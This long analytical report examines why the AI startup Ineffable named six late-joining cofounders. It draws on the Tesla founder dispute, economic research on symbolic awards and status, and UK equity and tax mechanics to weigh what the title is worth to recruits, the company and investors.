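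### The fight over who founded Tesla

The electric car company Tesla Motors was once the subject of a lawsuit over who could accurately be called a founder. Two engineers, Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, incorporated the company in July 2003, and Ian Wright joined them within months. In February 2004 Elon Musk led its first large funding round, contributing about $6.5 million of the $7.5 million, and became chairman. JB Straubel, an engineer who had already been working on electric vehicles, joined that spring and became chief technology officer.

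Tesla replaced Eberhard as chief executive in 2007. In May 2009, Eberhard sued Musk and the company in California for libel, slander and breach of contract. Among other complaints, he objected to Musk presenting himself as a founder, and asked the court to declare that he and Tarpenning were the only founders. A judge struck out that request in July. The parties settled in September, and one public term was that Eberhard, Tarpenning, Wright, Musk and Straubel could all be called cofounders.

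The settlement bound the people who made it but did not create a legal definition. It shows that a company and its early leaders can agree years later on a list of founders that includes people who were absent when the company began. Lemkin (2019) still wrote in *The Ultimate Guide For Scaling Sales & Raising Capital* that Musk "didn't really found Tesla" and described him as its first investor. Yet Musk has a good claim by Lemkin's own standard for latecomers, since he arrived about seven months in and the company might not have survived without his money.

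On timing alone, the Tesla case supports Ineffable's use of "cofounder". Straubel joined Tesla eight to ten months after it was incorporated, and the press named Ineffable's six cofounders a little under ten months after Ineffable's incorporation. Straubel's role is also the closest match, because he was a technical specialist hired to build what the company was set up to build.

The circumstances were much less alike. Tesla was small and short of money when Musk and Straubel arrived, and Musk supplied most of its first large funding round. By the time the settlement called them cofounders, both had worked on Tesla for about five years and its first car was on sale. Ineffable's six received the title when the company had no product, and most of them had no public record of work there. Eberhard had not only registered Tesla but also had the plan, run the company for its first four years, and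 wanted only himself and Tarpenning credited as founders. Rose registered Ineffable and seems content to be called an adviser, so nobody inside the company is publicly contesting the list.

### Founding advisers and founding engineers

Companies have invented several labels for people who joined early but weren't quite founders. "Founding engineer" usually means one of the first technical employees. Lemkin at first disliked the label "founding employees", but later accepted giving such titles to one or two of the earliest hires, because doing so requires little of the company and acknowledges the risk they took. Casnocha suspects that chief executives use "founding team" when they want the loyalty that comes with calling someone a "cofounder" but can't bear to share the credit, and he tells them to give that person the cofounder title instead.

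Jothy Rosenberg, who has founded or run nine startups, describes a founder title that meant even less in Manning's *The founding team*. He joined the computer maker MasPar as employee number 12, and the company made him "honorary founder number 6" because of his earlier research at Duke University. The title came with no stock. At a later company, Dover, he recruited five senior technical people, and all six became the founding team. Ineffable may be giving Oh and the AlphaStar veterans the title partly for earlier work, as MasPar did with Rosenberg.

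Rose's label, "founding adviser", describes him fairly well. He was there at the start and running the company was not his job, though the label leaves out his eight months as a director. "Founding team" would have suited Gorham just as well, who was already described that way in April, and anyone else who had joined by then. Even "founding" would be generous for someone who first spoke to Silver in the summer, and an outsider would learn more from "head of research engineering".

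## What does the title offer a recruit apart from money?

The Next Web claims that "the title works as compensation". If that is right, some recruits will accept a smaller salary or fewer shares to be called a cofounder, even if the job is the same. Alexandre Laterre, for example, would presumably run research engineering at Ineffable in much the same way if his title were "head of research engineering" instead of cofounder. Nobody has shown that any of the six accepted less pay for the title. Research on scientists' pay and on symbolic awards suggests that the title is probably worth something to them, but much less than the job that comes with it.

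### Influence, standing, credentials and credit

The word "cofounder" adds little to a recruit's real authority inside the company. As head of reinforcement learning, Oh should have a large say in the research with or without it. The title may help informally, since Silver might hesitate to overrule or dismiss someone he has publicly called a cofounder, and junior staff might defer more to that person. But Silver probably owns enough of the company to outvote all six together.

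A recruit's standing among other researchers depends more on the title. People in the field can already look up who worked on AlphaStar. They learn from the title that Silver was willing to share the credit for his company with the recruit, which is a bigger compliment if he rarely does so.

The title could also be a credential for a later job or company, though AI researchers seem to raise money mainly on what they have built. When Thore Graepel launched a London lab called Metis Reasoning in October 2026, Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, introduced him by his work on AlphaGo, then ten years old, and added that he was reportedly raising a large round. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, used the same credit in her headline. The summary of her article also quotes an unnamed "co-founder" of the lab, apparently someone else.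 A month earlier, Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, had identified Emulate's founders by their work on Genie, a DeepMind project. Silver had been a cofounder before, at Elixir Studios, but headlines about Ineffable call him the creator of AlphaGo.

The title is probably worth least as a credential to Oh, Czarnecki and Espeholt, whose names are already attached to well-known systems. Gorham and Apps have more to gain. If Gorham wanted to start a company, "cofounder of Ineffable" would get her more meetings than "head of operations". A careful investor would then ask what she had done there, and a good answer would depend on the authority she really had.

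The title offers a recruit public credit, which is worth having only if Ineffable succeeds. In that case the title might matter a lot, because journalists and historians start from the list of founders. Scientists normally get credit through their papers, but AI companies keep much of their work secret. If Ineffable does too, the list of cofounders could become the main public record of who was responsible.

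### Do scientists accept less money for other rewards?

The closest evidence on this question comes from the economist Scott Stern, whose *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. Some employers gave their scientists more freedom than others to pursue and publish research. The ablest scientists can get both more money and more freedom, so comparing the salaries of different people would hide any trade between the two. Stern therefore compared the offers each person had received, and found that the jobs with more freedom paid less. This also held when he left out the academic jobs.

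These biologists resemble Ineffable's researchers in the most important ways, since they were highly trained and were choosing between real jobs. But they were earlier in their careers, and the sums were far smaller than those in AI. Some may also have seen publishing as an investment that would raise their pay later, and a researcher could see a cofounder title the same way.

But the biologists gave up money for a real feature of the job. Stern's result therefore supports the idea that Ineffable can attract researchers at lower pay by offering open-ended science and a great deal of computing power. It does not show that the same people would accept less for a title alone. To test that, someone would have to compare two offers with the same duties and prospects, only one of which included the title.

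### Recognition without money

Several economists have tested whether people respond to recognition that has no cash value, and have generally found that they do. In *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) hired students with a non-governmental organisation for a database project. They told some of the students that whoever performed best would receive a congratulatory card. These students did about 12% more work on average than those who weren't told about it. That is a large effect for a card, but the experiment measured how hard people compete for an award in a temporary job. Ineffable's recruits didn't win their titles in a contest, and they already have strong reasons to work hard.

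*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports a larger experiment that is closer to the case of a new member of an organisation. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened new editors of the German-language Wikipedia to remove vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts. From the remaining 370 or so, she picked 150 at random to receive a digital award called the "Edelweiss with Star". Respected editors backed the scheme, and an official page listed the winners.

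Over the eleven rounds, Gallus followed 4,007 newcomers. In the month after the award, 42% of the recipients made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the others, a difference of about one more active newcomer for every 14 awards. The recipients were also more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. They were more willing to do dull coordination work, which Gallus took as a sign that they had begun to think of themselves as members of the community.

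Gallus's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a title alone. The recipients got no money or authority, and they couldn't use the award in their careers because they wrote under pseudonyms. If a small graphic can keep an anonymous volunteer on Wikipedia, being called a cofounder could plausibly strengthen a researcher's attachment to Ineffable. But Gallus measured whether existing volunteers stayed. Her result is therefore more relevant to Gorham, who seems to have received the cofounder title after at least a few months at the company, than to the claim that the title brought people in. Volunteers also give up no salary when they stop editing, while a senior researcher may be turning down millions of dollars elsewhere.

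Recognition also matters in paid work. In *Awards at work* (2010), Cueni, Frey and Neckermann found that call centre employees at a large international bank performed better after winning an award than comparable colleagues who had not won one. They thought concern for one's image was the most likely cause. In *Awards at Work* (2012), the same economists found that winning also improved performance on tasks that didn't count towards the award, and that the improvement was substantially larger after a first award than after later ones. If founder titles work the same way, the cofounder title should mean less to Czarnecki, whom investors already counted among the founding team at Fundamental, than to someone who has never had one.

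An experiment by Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) is another reason to doubt that the title can replace cash at a company like Ineffable. They varied how meaningful a job seemed to workers, and offered some of them money and others recognition. Money raised effort whether or not the work seemed meaningful, but recognition had less effect when it did, perhaps because recognition and meaning appeal to the same motive. Someone who joins Ineffable because they believe in Silver's approach already has a meaningful job, so the title may add little, whereas the evidence suggests that more money would still help.

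### Why the title is worth less when more people hold it

A company can give out as many titles as it likes, but it can't create unlimited status, because a person can only rank above others if those others rank below. *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) divides an organisation into classes and defines a person's status as the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. Suppose a company has *n* people, *k* of them cofounders, and nobody cares about any other rank. Each cofounder then has a status of *n* − *k* and everyone else has a status of −*k*, so the total across the company is always zero.

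*Status incentives* (Besley and Ghatak, 2008) uses a slightly different rule. In its model, a title costs the employer nothing, and its value to each holder falls in a straight line as the share of people who hold it rises. In the simplest version, the value is proportional to the share of colleagues who don't have the title. The table applies both rules to an invented company of 40 people and sets the title's maximum value on Besley and Ghatak's scale at 100.

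| Cofounders among 40 people | Status of each cofounder (Moldovanu and colleagues) | Status of everyone else (Moldovanu and colleagues) | Value to each cofounder (Besley and Ghatak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | −1 | 97.5 |
| 7 | 33 | −7 | 82.5 |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | Nobody left | 0 |

Going from one cofounder to seven lowers the original founder's status by about 15% in this example, which he might happily accept in exchange for a good team. The loss also depends on the size of the company. In a company of ten people, the same change would cut his status from 9 to 3.

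In the table, the company promotes people who already work there. If it instead hires a new cofounder from outside, the existing cofounders keep the same status under the rule used by Moldovanu and colleagues, because just as many people are below them as before. Only the untitled staff lose status, since each now has one more person above them. Most of Ineffable's six seem to have joined from outside with the title or received it soon after, so on this view the untitled staff who were already there have the most to complain about.

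Moldovanu and colleagues also worked out how an employer should divide people into classes to get the most effort from those who compete for rank. They found that the top class should contain exactly one person, whatever the spread of ability. If outstanding talent is rare enough, there should be only two classes, with one person in the top class and everyone else in the other. Ineffable looked like this from outside in April 2026, when Silver was its only named founder. But the economists modelled a contest among people who had already joined, and their employer didn't have to compete with companies like OpenAI to hire anyone. A company that badly needs six particular people may reasonably accept weaker incentives later in order to hire them now.

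The formulas also leave out people outside the company, who are much of the title's audience. A researcher at Ineffable probably cares at least as much about the opinion of former colleagues at DeepMind as about that of current colleagues, and those former colleagues will judge the title by how many people hold it across the industry. If every neolab names seven cofounders, the title will lose value at all of them. Each company has little reason to limit the titles it gives out, because it gets the benefit of each one and shares the damage with its competitors.

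Besley and Ghatak's model otherwise gives The Next Web's claim its best theoretical support. In the model, an employer that can award status pays smaller bonuses, which is what it would mean for a title to work as compensation. The gain is greatest where good work is hard to verify and very valuable, and a research laboratory without a product fits both conditions. But the title in the model rewards people who have already produced good work for the company, and everyone must believe that only the deserving get it. It becomes worthless if the employer hands it out as a favour. Outsiders can't judge whether most of Ineffable's six have earned the title in this way, so they have to trust Silver's judgment of what the six will do or go by the six's work elsewhere.

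### The managers who managed very little

The best measurements of title inflation come from much less prestigious jobs. American employers must generally pay overtime when someone works more than 40 hours a week. They are exempt if the person earns a fixed salary above a threshold and mainly does managerial, administrative or professional work. Outsiders can check the salary, but often have only the job title to judge the duties by. In *Too Many Managers*, Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023) used job listings to test whether employers give inflated titles to avoid paying overtime.

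The federal overtime threshold was $455 a week when Cohen and colleagues studied it. Just above that threshold, firms' use of managerial titles for salaried jobs jumped by 485%. The titles included "Director of First Impressions", for a front-desk worker, and "Assistant Bingo Manager". The researchers found no such jump at $455 among hourly employees of the same firms, whom a title could not exempt from overtime, or in the five states that set their own thresholds. It is hard to think of an explanation other than avoiding overtime pay that fits all three results.

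In one case they describe, store managers at Family Dollar worked 60 to 90 hours a week, mostly stocking shelves, running tills, unloading trucks and cleaning. The managers said they spent only five to ten of those hours managing, and a court awarded 1,424 of them $35 million in unpaid overtime.

The legal motive doesn't apply to Ineffable, because calling someone a cofounder doesn't exempt the company from any pay it owes them. Cohen and colleagues found more of these titles where employees had weak legal protection and few other jobs to go to. Senior AI researchers have more bargaining power because they have plenty of other offers, so one who accepts a title in place of money presumably thinks the title is worth having.

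The difficulty of judging the work behind a title does carry over. An employer can inflate a title most easily when outsiders can see the title but not the duties, which is roughly the position of anyone reading a list of cofounders on LinkedIn. The study also gives recruits reason to doubt the title's value as a credential, since Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that the inflated titles led to better pay or faster careers later. Ineffable's six have better prospects than the bingo manager did because they have much more responsibility, and future employers will pay for that responsibility rather than for the title.

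### What the title can cost the company

A founding credit may cost less than cash on the day the company grants it, but some of the bill can arrive later.

The title may also discourage employees who don't get it. If some early researchers joined in the spring without the title, they may now work under a cofounder who arrived after them. Nobody at Ineffable has complained in public, but the risk is well known, and Gallus designed her experiment around it. She thought random awards were safe only if the people who missed out couldn't be identified and, ideally, didn't know the award existed. She didn't randomise the higher awards, because editors who had won the first one and worked for the next might lose heart if they didn't get it. Ineffable's early staff, by contrast, almost certainly know about the group photograph in Fortune.

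Besley and Ghatak's model allows for this kind of resentment. If missing out hurts as much as winning pleases, introducing a status reward in the model always leaves employees worse off on average. The employer can ignore the harm as long as its staff are better off staying than leaving. Once they have equally good jobs to go to, it has to compensate them or lose them. Researchers good enough to work at Ineffable usually have somewhere else to go, so Silver can't safely ignore how those without the title feel.

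Giving the title early also uses up a reward that the company might want later. Auriol and Renault (2008), who also treat status as scarce, conclude in *Status and incentives* that in a long working relationship the employer should make junior people wait, then reward good performance with more pay and higher status together. Gorham's apparent move from "founding team" to "cofounder" looks a little like that. Someone who arrives as a cofounder has no higher founding title to earn, so Ineffable will have to reward that person's successes with money, shares or more authority.

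The title is also hard to take back. A company can give the job of head of science to someone else, but it can't easily announce that someone is no longer a cofounder, because the word describes how the company began and the announcement would amount to admitting that the original claim was false. Tesla's founders agreed on who counted as a cofounder only after a lawsuit. Silver would find it similarly awkward to tell an early engineer in 2028 that she can't join a list that was still growing in September 2026.

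Public titles also make departures more conspicuous. The photo caption in Kahn's article named all seven cofounders, so any reader can now count how many are left, as the press has done when cofounders quit other AI companies. If Laterre left next year, the headline "Ineffable cofounder quits" would interest investors and everyone the company was trying to hire, whereas the loss of a head of research engineering would interest a few specialists. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would leave is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The title might lower each person's chance of leaving if it strengthens loyalty, as the Wikipedia award seems to have done. But even at 5% each, the chance of losing at least one within a year would be about one in four.

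## How much equity could a late-named cofounder receive?

A cofounder title doesn't come with a fixed number of shares, and nobody has published what any of Ineffable's six late-named cofounders own. Kahn gives no stakes, and neither does The Next Web, though its argument that the title stands in for pay would be much easier to judge with them. At the April valuation of $5.1 billion, each 1% is worth $51 million on paper, so a recruit has good reason to care more about the shares than the title. How much of that they would ever receive depends heavily on when they got their equity and in what form.

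### What the register shows

The only public evidence on who owns Ineffable predates its seed round. CorpSignals lists an owner of at least 75%, almost certainly Silver, who took that stake in late January or February 2026.

British companies report significant control in broad bands, the highest of which is 75% or more, so Silver could have held anything from three quarters of the company to all of it. If the April investors bought only new shares, the round would have left the earlier shareholders with 78.4% of the company. If Silver held exactly 75% before the round, he would have kept about 59%, leaving 19.6% for the other earlier shareholders. If he held 100%, he would have kept the full 78.4%.

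A company must tell Companies House when an owner drops into a lower band, and CorpSignals still showed Silver in the 75% band about a month after Ineffable announced the round. If that entry was up to date and refers to shares rather than votes, he owned at least 96% before the round. But commercial copies of the register can lag behind it, so it is safer to conclude that Rose, the six and any other early shareholders besides Silver together held between zero and a fifth of the company after the round, not counting options.

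The company's three filings about new shares are another clue. The March and April filings are three pages each, and the May filing is eight. Filings usually get longer when there are more classes of share to describe, so the May one probably covers at least part of the seed round. The March and April filings are more relevant to the six because they should give the price paid for each share. If Ineffable sold shares for a fraction of a penny in March, the buyers were probably founders or staff, whereas a price close to the seed round's would suggest the buyer was an investor.

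Ineffable's first confirmation statement, an annual return in which a British company confirms its details, should name the shareholders, since the first one has to list them and their holdings. The company's first year ended on 18 November 2026 and the law allows 14 days to file, so the statement was due on about 2 December. Even a full list would leave out unexercised options, and a trust or nominee company can hold shares on someone's behalf. The articles of association, which are also public, would help to interpret the list, because companies with venture investors often use them to set out what each class of share receives in a sale and what people forfeit if they leave.

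### Why a few months can change the price

Founders normally buy their shares when they register the company. It has no assets yet, so 1% of it may cost less than a pound. They owe no tax then because they have paid what the shares are worth, and nearly everything they later make on the shares is a capital gain.

After the seed round, the same 1% was priced at $51 million. Someone who receives shares through their job must either pay the market value or pay income tax on the discount. The top rate in Britain is 47%, counting National Insurance, the payroll tax that funds state benefits. If the tax authority, HMRC, valued a recruit's shares at the investors' price, a free 1% would bring a tax bill of about $24 million on shares the recruit probably couldn't sell. In practice HMRC would accept a lower value, because investors' shares carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Even at half the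 investors' price, the bill would be about $12 million.

The period of cheap shares may have ended well before April. While Silver was still raising the money, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* cited a Financial Times report that investors would value the company at roughly $4 billion before their investment. Once such a figure is public, a company will struggle to persuade HMRC that its shares are worth almost nothing.

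Agreeing early to join doesn't preserve the early share price either, because tax depends on the value on the day someone acquires shares or the company grants them an option. Suppose Oh had agreed to join in January, waited out a non-compete, and started in September. Unless Silver had issued him shares near the beginning, he would have faced September's value. He might reasonably call himself a cofounder because of the January conversation, but his equity would be on the same terms as a late recruit's.

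Gorham may have a second financial interest in the company. Her old firm, Flying Fish, made the largest investment in its ten-year history in the April round, and GeekWire reported that much of the money came through a separate fund set up solely for it. Partners in venture firms usually take a share of the profits on the firm's investments, and some keep part of that share after they leave. If Gorham did, she could gain from Ineffable's success without owning any of its shares directly. Nobody has reported what she agreed with Flying Fish.

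### Options, growth shares and British tax

Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, describes Enterprise Management Incentives (EMI) as Britain's most favourable tax-advantaged share scheme. An employee normally pays no income tax or National Insurance on exercising an EMI option, according to HMRC's staff manual page *ETASSUM50100*. They may owe capital gains tax when they sell the shares, possibly at a flat rate of 18%, according to *Enterprise management incentives grow in popularity* by the accountancy firm BGM. The 18% rate covers only the first £1 million of gains in a lifetime, and the top rate after that is 24%.

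Parliament designed EMI for small companies. On 6 April 2026 the limit on a company's gross assets rose from £30 million to £120 million, and the limit on staff doubled to 500. Three weeks later Ineffable announced that it had raised several times £120 million. Its gross assets are almost certainly too large for it to grant EMI options now, so anyone who joined in the summer would have been too late to receive them.

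Someone who joined before the seed round might have been able to receive EMI options. HMRC's *ETASSUM52060* applies the asset limit on the day of the grant and does not count money investors have paid for shares not yet issued. Ineffable could therefore have granted the options until shortly before it issued the seed shares, if it met the scheme's other conditions. But the scheme also limits each employee to options over £250,000 of shares, valued at the date of the grant, and the whole company to £6 million. At the seed valuation, £250,000 would cover less than 0.01% of Ineffable. If HMRC had accepted a valuation of, for illustration, £10 million in January, the same limit would have covered 2.5%.

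Larger companies mostly use ordinary options or growth shares. Ordinary options have no size limit. The recipient owes no tax when the company grants the option, but on exercise HMRC taxes the difference between the strike price and the shares' value as if it were salary. A British company can set the strike price almost as low as it likes, so a late recruit can get a lower price than investors paid. A lower strike price makes the option more valuable to the recruit, but HMRC then taxes more of the gain as income.

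Growth shares are real shares that pay out only if the company's value rises above a hurdle, usually set at or somewhat above its value on the day of issue. Because the shares would be worth little if the company were sold that day, the recruit can buy them cheaply, and any later profit is normally taxed as a capital gain. The recruit takes the risk that HMRC will decide the shares were worth more than the price paid. If Ineffable has issued growth shares, they should appear in its filings as a separate class. No public source identifies which of these arrangements it uses.

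### What 1% might be worth

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has reported that any of the six holds 1%.

Suppose a recruit has a 1% stake in Ineffable just after the seed round, worth $51 million. The company later sells new shares, which dilutes existing holders by 20% and reduces the recruit's stake to 0.8%. If the company is then worth $15 billion, the stake is worth $120 million.

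Someone who bought the shares for almost nothing gains nearly the full $120 million. Someone with an option to buy them at the seed price has to pay $51 million, so they gain $69 million. The next table accounts for tax, at 24% on capital gains and 47% on income, but leaves out smaller reliefs and charges.

| Form of the original 1% | Gain before tax | Left after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought for almost nothing at the start | $120 million | About $91 million |
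| Ordinary option with a strike price near zero | $120 million | About $64 million |
| Growth shares with the hurdle at the seed price | $69 million | About $52 million |
| Ordinary option struck at the seed price | $69 million | About $37 million |

Two cofounders could both start with 1%, and one could end up with two and a half times as much money as the other. The gap is wider if the company does badly. At a value of $3 billion, one cofounder's 0.8% would still be worth $24 million, while the other's option, struck at the seed price, would be worth nothing.

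That option can also be worthless after the company's headline value has risen, because new investment increases the company's total value but divides it among more shares. With 20% dilution, Ineffable would have to be worth about $6.4 billion before its share price returned to its April level. If it raised money at $6 billion, a recruit with this option would still have gained nothing.

### Leaving early and getting paid last

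Startup equity commonly vests over four years, and someone who leaves in the first year gets none of it. If the recruit in the example left after 18 months, they would keep 37.5% of the option, and their gain at $15 billion would fall from $69 million to about $26 million. On that schedule, anyone who started in August or September 2026 will have no vested equity until late summer 2027. Founders' shares often vest too, because investors insist on it, though a company may count the months a founder worked before the investment toward vesting. Ineffable hasn't published its terms.

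Walker (2026) points out in *Founder vs Employee Equity Ownership at Every Stage* that founders typically hold shares that only have to vest, whereas employees must also exercise their options to own any shares. In the example, exercising them would cost $51 million plus tax. Many British startups let staff exercise only when the company is sold or listed, so that the proceeds cover the cost, but employees may then wait many years for any cash.

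A secondary sale can shorten the wait, and Walker reports that founders are far more likely than employees to get one. If the cofounder title brought the same chance to sell early that founders get, it would have a cash value that a salary comparison would not include. No one has reported that Ineffable offers this to any of the six.

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares with a *liquidation preference*, which entitles them to a fixed sum from a sale before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The usual version lets them choose between getting their money back and taking their percentage of the price. Ineffable's terms aren't public, but suppose its seed investors have this version and someone buys the company for $2 billion before it issues any more shares. Their 21.6% would bring them about $431 million, so they would take their $1.1 billion back. The remaining $900 million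 would go to the holders of the other 78.4%, and someone with 1% of the company would get about $11.5 million rather than $20 million (1% of the price). If the company sold for $1.1 billion or less, that person would get nothing.

Above $5.1 billion, the seed investors would do better to take their percentage than to use their preference. Later investors would have their own preferences. In the $15 billion example, they would have paid $3 billion for their 20%. If Ineffable then sold for $10 billion, they would take back the $3 billion first, and the recruit's shares would be worth $70 million instead of $80 million. Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company lists on a stock exchange, so the preferences matter mainly if Ineffable is sold for a disappointing price, which is a realistic possibility for a company with no product and an unproven method.

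### What founders and executives get elsewhere

According to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026*, the median founding team owns about 56% of its company after a seed round, and the median pool of shares set aside for employees is 12.1%. The founders' median drops to 36% after the Series A, the next large round. By the Series C, employees have slightly more than the founders, at 16.8% against 16.1%. Founders of AI companies keep somewhat more. At the Series B, for instance, their median is 27.3%, compared with 21.8% at other startups.

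Ineffable's seed investors bought only about 21.6% of the company, so it had more equity left to divide than the typical company in Carta's data. A pool of 12.1% would be worth about $617 million at the April valuation. Six people could each receive 1%, but that would use up half the pool and leave much less for the engineers and researchers Ineffable still has to hire.

Most of Carta's companies are ordinary American startups, and their percentages don't transfer well to one worth $5.1 billion. The newsletter *Carta Data Minute* put the threshold for the top 5% of Series A valuations at $585 million in the second quarter of 2026. Ineffable was worth nearly nine times as much at its seed round, a stage earlier. When a startup is worth $20 million, 1% is $200,000 on paper, and a good engineer might want more than that to leave a safe job. At Ineffable, 0.1% is $5.1 million. Ineffable could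 offer a recruit a small fraction of the usual percentage and still be generous, though how generous it has to be depends on what its rivals offer.

Carta has also measured how founders divide shares among themselves. *Two-Founder Startups Split Equity More Equally Than Larger Teams* (Walker, 2026) shows the division at 40,228 American startups before any outside funding.

| Number of founders | Median split in 2025, largest holder first | Teams that split equally |
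|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 / 49 | 44% |
| 3 | 45 / 33 / 20 | 27% |
| 4 | 40 / 25 / 19 / 12 | 17% |
| 5 | 36 / 22 / 17 / 12 / 8 | 5% |

Large founding teams rarely split equity equally, and the chief executive usually gets the most. Even so, the median stake for a fifth founder is 8%. After dilution from Ineffable's seed round, that would be about 6.3%, or $320 million at the April valuation. The six can't all have held 8% in February, because their stakes would have totaled 48% and one person already held at least 75%.

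In the typical team of five, the largest holder has 36%. Ineffable's ownership in early 2026 therefore looked like that of a company with one founder and perhaps some minor shareholders. That isn't unusual, since 36% of the startups founded on Carta in 2025 had a single founder. But this ownership makes it unlikely that Silver and the six divided the company among themselves at the start, as cofounders normally do. He could have given them substantial equity later, but they would have received it as recruits.

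Executives at AI startups also seem to choose between cash and shares. At most startups, executives with higher salaries also get more equity. But Walker and Neville (2026) report in *Carta Data Minute* that at AI startups between the seed round and the Series B, the executives with the highest salaries tend to have the least equity and those with modest salaries have the most.

One explanation is that people who believe in the company choose shares, while those with a mortgage or less faith choose cash. Another is that the figures mix different kinds of company. If Carta ranked equity by percentage, a lab with a billion dollars would show high salaries and tiny stakes, while a small startup would show the reverse, even if nobody at either had traded one for the other. On either explanation, Ineffable can afford to pay well in cash. The finding concerns a trade between salary and equity rather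 than titles, so it only weakly supports The Next Web's claim that a founding credit saves a company money.

### Silver's promise to give his proceeds away

Silver promised to give away whatever he earns from his Ineffable equity. He made the promise through Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to commit money from the sale of their companies. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reported that the pledge was the largest in the charity's history and would probably come to "multiple billions".

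That phrase is another hint about who owns the company. If Silver had between 59% and 78.4% after the seed round, his stake was worth between $3 billion and $4 billion, which is consistent with the phrase. Even a $2 billion stake would be about 39% of the company at the April valuation. He could own less if the estimate assumes that Ineffable will become much more valuable.

The promise covers only Silver's proceeds, and nobody has reported a similar one from any of the six. His promise might make him more willing to share equity, since he doesn't plan to keep the money. But each 1% he gave a recruit would mean $51 million less, at April's price, for the charities he plans to support. He would also lose some control, because he can vote his shares until he sells them.

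## What do investors and news readers learn from the title?

Ineffable announced its $1.1 billion seed round more than four months before the press called anyone but Silver a cofounder, so the September announcement can't have helped raise that money. It could still influence the next round, and the public has already learned from it who counts as a founder. Investors can ask for the documents behind a title, but news readers usually can't.

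### One founder in April

On their own pages, the investors named only Silver. Huang and Lin credited him with having the team to scale up reinforcement learning but didn't say who was on it. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, written for the investor EQT, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues traced Silver's work from Atari games to mathematical proof without mentioning any of his coworkers. Index Ventures questioned him about governance, culture and his long-term plans, and presented his answers as a main reason to invest.

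Of the two lead investors, Lightspeed says Ineffable was founded in 2025, while Sequoia lists 2026 on its portfolio page. Either year is defensible, because Rose registered the company in 2025 and Silver formally joined it in 2026. Apparently, neither firm needed a settled account of how the company began before investing.

The investors may have known more than they published about the unnamed team that Index Ventures praised. Someone raising a billion dollars would normally tell investors whom he hoped to hire, and might keep the names out of the press while those people still had other jobs. If Silver mentioned Oh or Espeholt in those meetings, their names could have helped him raise the money. But the investors would have been paying for a particular researcher's agreement to join, which is worth the same whatever title appears on that person's LinkedIn profile in September. They also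 expected more hiring, as a text carried by New Business reported that the British public investors meant to support Ineffable as it "grows its team".

### What the next investors might infer

Ineffable will probably need more money, because large experiments use a great deal of computing power. A later investor would learn little about commitment from the six titles, because someone who plans to stay for two years can accept one as easily as someone who plans to stay for ten. Leaving a senior job for an unproven company is better evidence because it is a sacrifice that would be hard to fake, and an investor can see it without the title.

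The titles might also suggest that the leadership team is complete, but the six job descriptions are better evidence of that.

An investor could learn most from the title about how far the company depends on Silver. If he had fallen ill or left in April, the company could have lost much of its value. Oh and Czarnecki reduce that risk by being at the company. Calling them cofounders also implies that they have the standing to overrule Silver's bad ideas or to carry on without him. That would be valuable if true, but it depends on votes and board seats, and Silver probably controls the votes.

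Todd Hall, who studies organisations at the University of Kansas, thinks investors do worry about people who start companies alone. In the University of Kansas' *Entrepreneurs need partners unless solo founder has broad and deep experience*, he says that cofounders "signal legitimacy" and that a lone founder makes investors wonder whether the idea is bad or the person is terrible to work with. Hall and his coauthor, Travis Howell, used data from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the company database Crunchbase, and counted a company as successful if it was sold or went public. Solo founders were at a disadvantage, but a smaller one if they had deep or broad experience. Silver has deep experience and some breadth from cofounding a games company, and few investors who met him in early 2026 are likely to have suspected that nobody wanted to work with him.

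### The AngelList experiment

In *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014) tested what investors look for in a startup by varying the information they saw about it. AngelList, an online platform that matches startups with individual investors, regularly emailed its users about promising companies. Each email described the business idea and the amount the company wanted to raise. It could also include the founding team's background, the company's traction (such as revenue or user growth) and the names of its current investors. AngelList left out any of these that fell below its quality threshold, and investors knew that an omission was a bad sign.

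For eight weeks in the summer of 2013, the researchers randomly removed some of the information that had passed the threshold. One investor might receive an email about a startup that mentioned its founders' impressive careers, while another received the same email without that information. No investor received two versions of the same email. The researchers sent 16,981 emails about 21 real startups to 4,494 investors, who opened just under half of them.

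On average, investors clicked through to the company's profile from 16.5% of the emails they opened. Information about the team raised the click rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13% of the average rate. Information about traction or current investors had no statistically significant effect overall, although the least experienced investors responded to all three kinds of information.

The difference between team and traction is less clear than that summary suggests. The estimated effect of traction was 1.6 points, only 0.6 below the effect of the team, and when two effects are this similar, one can easily be statistically significant and the other not. The experiment is good evidence that investors care about the team, but weaker evidence that they care about it more than sales.

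Investors might value a strong team for two reasons. Talented people have other options, so their choice of a startup suggests that its idea is good. They may also be better at carrying the idea out. Bernstein and colleagues distinguished between these reasons by looking at investors who specialised in the startup's field. Specialists can judge the idea themselves, so they should care less about the team if it serves only as a clue to the idea. But these specialists responded to the team just as strongly as other investors did. In *Shai Bernstein*, Zimmerman (2015) reports Bernstein's explanation that an investor who can judge an idea still needs someone else to execute it. If later investors think the same way about Ineffable, they will value Oh for the research he can run rather than for his title.

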